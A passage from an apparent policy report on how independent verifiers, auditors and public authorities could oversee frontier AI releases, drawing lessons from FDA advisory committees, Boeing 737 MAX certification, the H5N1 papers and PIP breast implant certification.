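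These gaps might close. The accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The deadline would be around the start of February 2027.

| Arrangement | Who admits verifiers | Must a developer use one? | Who sets the standard | What a good result brings |
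|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The government licenses them | Yes | The government sets the result, and private regulators choose the methods | The developer meets its legal duty |
| Ball's proposal | A government commission licenses them | No | The private bodies | Protection from tort claims over customers' misuse |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state agency registers auditors, and SB 813 sets criteria for designating verification organisations | No | State law, for covered audits | It can help to reduce liability |
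| White House accord | The accord doesn't specify | Yes, but only by voluntary promise | The companies, at joint meetings | No legal benefit |

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Unlike an annual auditor, these evaluators could see a problem while there was still time to change the release.

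The evaluators still depend on the companies, which can limit or end their access, but California may try to reduce that dependence. On 18 September, Newsom signed an order that brought forward some deadlines in the two new laws by about a year and asked an expert group how to strengthen the state's AI safety rules. Mondaq reports that the order raises the possibility of placing verification organisations on site at frontier companies. If the law guaranteed evaluators' access, a developer could not remove them for asking difficult questions, but it could still be slow to answer.

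Evaluators working inside companies could also pass warnings between them. Ball points out that developers who share safety information directly may break antitrust law, so they need an intermediary. Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI published an account of its own incident. A verifier working at both companies could have suggested the search in May or June, when OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs, if its contracts allowed it to warn one client about another's problem. Developers might resist such a clause because a rival could learn about their products from the warning.

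### When developers shop for a lenient verifier

If developers can choose their verifier, some will look for the least demanding one. Private certifiers of medical devices in Europe also compete for clients. Ball's remedy is to make choosing a lenient verifier risky. If the commission revokes a verifier's licence, all of its clients lose their legal protection.

Suppose Ferret's developer would save $5 million a year by choosing a lax verifier, but would lose its protection and face an extra $40 million in claims if that verifier lost its licence. Each of the verifier's other clients has a 3% chance a year of causing a scandal that ends the licence. With four other clients, the chance of losing the licence is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5%, so the expected loss is $4.6 million and the lax verifier still saves the developer money on average. With five, the chance rises to 14.1% and the expected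 loss to $5.7 million, so the developer should choose another verifier.

The threat works only if developers believe the commission would carry it out, and this becomes less likely as the verifier grows. If five of the six largest developers used the same lax verifier, revoking its licence would end protection for most of the industry in one day. Officials might well give a warning instead. Developers that expected this would have a reason to choose the same verifier, which is what the rule is meant to prevent. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

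The penalty could also remove protection from a developer that had passed every test, because its verifier had overlooked another company's faults. A milder rule could let such a developer keep its protection for 90 days while a different verifier examined it. This would be fairer, but a developer would have less reason to worry about how its verifier treated its other clients.

The commission could also test the verifiers directly. It could have a government laboratory or a rival verifier re-examine one in ten of the models a verifier had approved, and publish how often the results differed. If a lax verifier wrongly approved ten models and each had a 10% chance of being re-examined, the commission would have about a 65% chance of checking at least one of them. With so few frontier models, random checks would be slow to expose a lax verifier, so the commission might do better to re-examine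 all of the most dangerous models. It could then punish a lax verifier before any hospital came under attack.

### When the verifier needs its clients' fees

A verifier may become lenient because it can't afford to lose a client, even if no developer is shopping around for a lenient verifier. An accounting firm with 1,000 clients loses little income when one leaves, but a verifier with five frontier developers as clients, each paying $4 million a year, would lose a fifth of its income.

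Ball recognises the problem of independence, but the solutions he lists concern the verifier's staff. They include requiring employees to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people with recent industry experience off the verifier's board, and limiting the proportion of such people on its staff. These rules help because experts often move between companies and the bodies that study or oversee them. After finishing their work on the Carnegie report, two contributors moved to developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, joined Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser, joined OpenAI. But even a verifier whose employees have no ties to the industry can be afraid of losing a client.

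AB 1405 goes a little further by barring auditors whose financial interests would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Read literally, this might exclude every auditor that depends heavily on one developer's fees, and few specialised AI auditors might then qualify. If officials exempt ordinary fees, the rule will cover a shareholding or a large consulting contract, but auditors could still depend on fees from the developers they audit.

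The strongest evidence for a remedy comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed rate from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

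The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. AI test results are also harder to check than chimney emissions, because two competent testers can get different scores from the same model. But the reasons for false reporting would be much the same, and a legislature could copy the remedy by charging every frontier developer a levy and paying verifiers from the resulting fund.

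Random assignment would conflict with the regulatory market. Hadfield, Clark and Ball want developers to choose their verifiers because competition should keep costs down and encourage better methods. A developer that can't choose its verifier also can't reward one for finding a faster or more accurate test. As a compromise, developers could choose among the licensed verifiers but pay a fixed price into the common fund and keep the same verifier for several years. Verifiers then couldn't win clients by charging less, and they wouldn't fear dismissal after one unfavourable report. They might still become lenient near the end of the contract, so the commission could check their work more closely in the final year.

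### When an auditor can report but not stop a release

Even an honest and well-paid verifier may be unable to prevent a bad release. Suppose Ferret's verifier discovers a week before the public release that 50 hospitals need another three months to install a repair. Under Ball's proposal, the verifier could end the developer's legal protection if the release broke its standards. But waiting would cost the developer $90 million if it loses $30 million in sales each month. At 0.8 attacks a year and $20 million each, the expected cost of extra lawsuits is $16 million a year, even if every hospital wins in court. The developer would therefore make more money by releasing on schedule and giving up its certificate.

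The White House accord instead relies on an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that the company fixes the problems auditors find. The accord doesn't require the company to fix them before releasing the model. A committee with the power that Delaware's attorney general attributed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could halt the release, but its members would have to be willing to overrule executives who had promised investors a launch date.

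A legislature could let a verifier delay a release for a short, fixed time while a public authority reviews the verifier's evidence and decides whether to accept the risk. A 14-day hold on Ferret would cost its developer about $14 million. If the verifier wrongly objected to 10% of safe models, the holds would cost an average of $1.4 million per safe release, far less than if the verifier could block those models permanently.

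A hold would worsen the problem of developers paying their own verifiers. A verifier whose hold could cost a developer $14 million would have more reason to fear losing the contract, and the developer would have more reason to look for a verifier that never used the power. Introducing the hold without also changing who chooses and pays the verifier would therefore be unwise.

Verifiers might be more effective when developers want to slow down but don't trust one another. On 3 September, the main sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked all frontier laboratories to negotiate a framework for pacing development that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They proposed this as an addition to government action because they expect AI to advance faster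 than governments can respond.

One of Anthropic's promises to delay development applies only if all competitors with similar models can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic can't easily check whether they can, because they won't show it their confidential tests. A verifier with access to every company could confirm that each was keeping to an agreed delay without revealing any company's research to the others. It would not need the power to stop anyone, since the companies would already have agreed to wait. But if one withdrew, the verifier could only tell the others, and they might then resume as well.

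## What happened when other fields divided these decisions?

Other fields have long divided such decisions among companies, public authorities and outside experts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes outside advice on new drugs but decides alone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of these airliners later crashed. A US advisory board reviewed two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus before journals published them. In Europe, a private company certified breast implants that the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled with unapproved gel.

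| Case | Who defined the problem | Who chose the safeguards | Who accepted the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs in the US | Congress and the FDA | The FDA, through warnings and limits on use | The FDA |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA set the limits, and Boeing judged how serious each fault would be | Boeing | The FAA, relying partly on Boeing employees |
| H5N1 papers | The advisory board, at the government's request | The board proposed cuts, and the authors revised their papers | The journals, after advice from the US government |
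| PIP implants | The EU | PIP | The certifier, when it approved PIP's quality system |

### Drug approval with outside advisers

Before deciding whether to approve a new drug, the FDA can convene an advisory committee of outside doctors and scientists, along with patient, community and industry representatives. The members discuss the evidence, nearly always in public, and usually vote on questions the agency has written. The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice.

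*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 advisory committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the FDA's action matched 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared (88%). Among new drugs, the FDA had approved 142 of the 147 that committees supported (97%) and declined to approve 40 of the 60 they opposed (67%).

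Some of this agreement would occur even if the FDA ignored the votes, because the committees supported 71% of these new drugs and the agency approved 78%. If the two had decided independently, they would still have agreed about 62% of the time (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22).

Even agreement above that level doesn't prove that the advisers changed the agency's mind. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may predict what the FDA already intends to do, or that the agency may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. It could do so through the temporary members it adds for particular meetings, who made up half of the participants from 2017 to 2021. However, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that their recommendations matched the agency's action in 87.5% of meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, a difference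 that could easily be due to chance.

An advisory committee's vote against a drug often delayed approval rather than preventing it. The FDA had not approved 88% of these drugs a year after the vote, but it approved more of them later. Approved drugs waited a median of 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) followed decisions for only a year, which may be why it described the agency as more cautious than its advisers. New evidence may have justified many of the later approvals, but the FDA usually did not ask the committee to consider it.

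The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can overrule its advisers. In June 2021, it approved Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although 10 of the 11 members of its advisory committee had voted against it. Several members resigned in protest, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. The committee's vote couldn't stop the approval, but because it was public, everyone could see that the FDA had rejected its advisers' view.

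The FDA has also been asking for advice less often. It must refer a new drug to an advisory committee or explain in writing why it did not. Public Citizen, a consumer group, notes that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The agency might be saving committees for difficult cases or relying more on its own staff. Either way, the 88% figure covers only the decisions on which it chose to consult a committee.

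### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf, such as reviewing tests and approving documents. The manufacturer still pays and manages these employees.

In March 2017, the FAA certified the first 737 MAX by amending an existing certificate. The MAX was the twelfth model derived from the original 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. A false reading from a single sensor could set it off. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

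The House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX blamed faulty assumptions by the company's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" and "conflicted representation" among the main factors. The latter arose because Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA, which regulated their employer.

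One of Boeing's faulty assumptions was that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, but Boeing did not give the FAA that result. The company later admitted that two of its employees had also deceived FAA officials about how MCAS worked. Those officials were responsible for pilot training, and as a result, training materials for American airlines didn't mention the system.

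Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react affected how severe an MCAS fault was judged to be, as well as the choice of safeguards. A fault may be manageable if pilots can correct it in four seconds but catastrophic if they need ten. The FAA's limit of one in a billion applied only to catastrophic failures, so the assumption helped determine whether MCAS had to meet it.

Better information from Boeing might not have been enough, because the committee found that the FAA "missed its own opportunities" to change the aircraft's direction, as quoted in Business Jet Traveler. Democratic staff wrote the report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*, so readers might discount some of its judgements about blame. But Boeing's admission supports the central point that the regulator lacked important facts.

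Before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing redesigned the plane's MCAS software to compare readings from two sensors. The following month, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA more control over which of the manufacturers' employees could act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfered with those employees. Congress kept delegation because the FAA still couldn't do all the work itself.

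### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011, two research teams found mutations that let H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how influenza might spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted its own to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

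The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December, the board recommended publishing the main findings without the details that would help someone make the viruses, and the NIH agreed. Neither could make the journals comply, but both journals voluntarily held back the papers, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* explains.

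The board met again in March 2012, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers and presented further data at a World Health Organization meeting. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers did not seem to explain how to make a highly dangerous virus that could spread through the air. Knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for them in nature, and withholding them could damage international cooperation. On the first point, *Science* promised that the revised paper would make clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed ferrets that caught it from one another. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports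 that the virus killed ferrets only when researchers put very high doses into their windpipes.

The six dissenters saw the same evidence and still thought Fouchier's paper could help someone misuse the virus in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance was too poor to detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. More evidence changed the majority's view but did not produce agreement on a partly technical question.

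The board's first recommendation, to keep the details out of the journals, was also hard to carry out because some health officials and researchers would still need them. No suitable system for controlled access existed, and export-control laws would have made it impossible to share the withheld data, according to CTV News. One member said the board would have preferred to keep its original advice. Part of the reversal therefore reflected the lack of a workable safeguard rather than a new judgement that the risk was low.

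The board sent its advice to the NIH director and the health secretary, who accepted it in April. The board could never order the journals to publish or withhold anything. The Dutch government had more direct power over Fouchier, because it could require an export licence before he sent his paper abroad. He applied for one under protest and received it, and both papers appeared later that year.

In March, the US government had also introduced a policy for identifying dangerous research earlier. The board supported this because a finished manuscript is a poor place to begin a safety review. By then, the researchers have done the experiment, several people know the result, and the authors and the journal have strong reasons to publish. However, the policy covered only federally funded research.

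### Private certification of PIP breast implants

European law sets safety requirements for medical devices but leaves much of the checking to private certifiers, known as notified bodies. The manufacturer chooses and pays its certifier. PIP, a French breast implant maker, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which carried out 13 checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010 without reporting a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. From 2001 to 2010, PIP sold nearly a million defective implants.

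PIP had approval for one silicone gel but used a cheap industrial one in many of its implants and hid the evidence from auditors. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the certifier TÜV Rheinland argues that its task was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP deceived it too. French criminal courts agreed that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of the fraud.

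That did not settle whether TÜV should have noticed. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, pointed out that purchase orders the auditors had checked showed too little approved gel for the number of implants PIP was making, and none at all in 2004. The auditors had also played down serious, recurring departures from PIP's approved quality system and grown closer to the company over time. The court held that such clues justified an unannounced visit.

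In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through business records. They had to act only when evidence suggested that a device might not comply. A certifier that missed the first sign of a problem could therefore continue with routine checks.

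The French health-products agency, now called ANSM, relied on those checks. It had inspected PIP in June 2001, found many discrepancies and accepted the company's answers, and it did not inspect PIP again for almost nine years. ANSM's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020) acknowledges that TÜV did not send the agency its annual reports during that time. Both bodies were formally supervising PIP, but the agency had largely stopped inspecting it because TÜV was responsible for regular checks.

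Surgeons' reports of problems with PIP implants rose from 8 in 2007 to 34 in 2008, and one surgeon wrote to the agency repeatedly without getting a reply. The rising numbers, that surgeon's warning and a tip-off led to an inspection in March 2010, which exposed the fraud. Over the next 21 months, the agency received 11 times as many reports as in the previous nine years. These often described ruptures from 2008 or 2009, so many doctors had apparently seen failures without reporting them at the time.

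ANSM doubts that even a surprise inspection would have uncovered such an elaborate fraud earlier. The agency has an interest in that conclusion, and the missing gel purchases make it hard to accept fully. ANSM itself recommends that inspectors compare a company's raw material purchases with the number of products it makes.

In 2013, the European Commission gave certifiers a clearer basis for unannounced audits and sample tests, and required experts from the Commission and other countries to help assess a certifier before its government approved it, according to Medical Xpress' *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal* (2013). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) then made unannounced audits compulsory. They must take place at least once every five years, according to the Johner Institute. A certifier's employees must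 also wait three years before assessing a company they used to work for. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

Liability came much more slowly. In January 2026, nearly 16 years after inspectors discovered the fraud, a French court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. Others were still waiting for a decision. The threat of such distant liability may have done little to make auditors more careful.

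The EU may now relax some of its reforms. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would limit certifiers' unannounced audits to cases where safety data justified them or an authority asked for them, according to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the wider reform on 3 December 2026. Yeo (2026) reports in *EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk* that certifiers say the proposals would increase the risk to public health. However, the certifiers would also lose work under the proposals.

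The PIP case partly supports their objection. ANSM found that surgeons' reports before 2009 were too few to show that PIP's implants were worse than others, so an audit based on such reports would have come very late. An audit based on the purchase records could have happened in 2004, but only if someone had understood what the records meant.

### What the cases share

In each case, the decision-makers depended heavily on evidence from the company or researchers they were judging. Relying on such evidence doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. Fouchier's explanation of what had killed his ferrets was relevant, and the NSABB was right to consider it. A bad decision is more likely when nobody can check the evidence against something the company or researchers don't control. The FAA did not have Boeing's simulator result, and TÜV's auditors failed to compare PIP's gel purchases with its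 output.

The PIP case also shows that adding an independent reviewer reduces mistakes only if the existing reviewers stay as careful as before. Suppose an agency misses 10% of dangerous products and a certifier independently misses another 10%. Together they should miss 1%. If the agency stops checking because the certifier exists, they miss 10%, just as the agency did alone. If the certifier is also less careful than the agency was, they miss more than 10%.

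Outside advisers influenced decisions but didn't control when they were consulted. Two journals delayed publishing the H5N1 papers because of the NSABB, which had no authority over them, and the FDA usually acted as its advisory committees recommended. But the NSABB saw the papers only after the researchers had finished the work, and the FDA rarely asked its committees to reconsider a drug they had opposed.

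These four cases show how an arrangement can work or fail, but not which arrangement works best on average. Three of them are well known because of a disaster or public dispute. Suppose regulators delegate checks on 100 aircraft designs and do all the checks on 10 others themselves. If two designs in the first group and one in the second have a fatal fault, delegation will produce twice as many scandals, even though its failure rate is 2%, compared with 10% when regulators do the checks. The FDA figures avoid this problem because they cover both successes and failures, but they measure agreement, not whether the decisions were good for patients.

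### How far the lessons apply to AI

Frontier models change much faster than drugs, aircraft or implants. The FDA's median wait of 74 days between a favourable vote and approval is only the last part of a long process. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 56 days after the public launch of GPT-5.6, so a 74-day wait would have been longer than the gap between the two models. An unannounced audit every five years could miss several generations of models. The 30-day review in the American AI Security Act fits the pace of releases better, but leaves much less time to gather evidence.

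A regulator could save time by examining only what has changed since the last model, which is roughly how the FAA treated the 737 MAX. However, an older model's good record may not carry over to the new one. Boeing's new software made a new kind of failure possible in the 737. A small update to Ferret, the hypothetical hacking model, could likewise let it act on its own for much longer, so reviewers would need to look for new kinds of behaviour as well as higher scores.

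Systems that rely on finding faults after release are much less useful for open-weight models, because copies of the weights can't be recalled. Authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and France suspended the use of PIP's implants less than two weeks after the inspection. A developer can suspend a hosted model just as quickly. Open weights are more like the details in the H5N1 papers, which nobody could have recalled once the journals had published them.

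AI models also have many uses, whereas the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions and can weigh its benefits and side effects in the same patients. Ferret's benefits and harms may fall on different hospitals. Giving each group a different level of access makes the decision more like approving a drug for a particular use, but only while the developer can control who uses the model.

Finally, AI has few agreed safety tests. Drug reviewers can look at clinical trials, and aviation engineers can measure many failures against a numerical limit. Reviewers of a frontier model may be more like the NSABB's members, who read the same papers and disagreed about how much the papers would help an attacker. More specialists would improve the evidence but might not produce a clear answer, so waiting for experts to agree could delay a decision indefinitely.

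Some lessons still apply despite these differences, because they don't depend on a slow product or an established test. The most useful is to compare a developer's account with records it did not prepare for the reviewer, which would work whatever the model can do. Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts in its first search for security incidents. An inspector who compared the number of evaluations with the number of transcripts might have noticed the gap, much as PIP's auditors could have noticed the missing gel.

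Reviewers can also test the assumptions behind a safety argument without a perfect measure of danger. If Ferret's developer assumes that hospitals will install a repair within eight weeks, reviewers can ask the hospitals whether that is realistic. Boeing's four-second assumption shows how much can depend on one such number, so the developer should have to report any result that contradicts its own assumption.

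Outsiders also need a reliable way to report problems. After finding that its predecessor had ignored a surgeon's letters, ANSM recommended creating a single place to submit reports and replying to everyone who sent one. A similar system for AI could help when a company such as Hugging Face sees an attack before the developer recognises it. Such a system is more important because models change quickly, and a late report may describe a model that has already been replaced by one with the same fault.

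In the H5N1 case, the board wanted to give sensitive information only to some people, but there was no lawful and practical way to do it. Developers and governments can prepare for this problem by setting up trusted-access programmes, checking potential users and agreeing on legal terms before they know what the next model will be able to do. If they wait until testing is over, they may have to choose between releasing a dangerous model widely and withholding it from people who could use it for defence.
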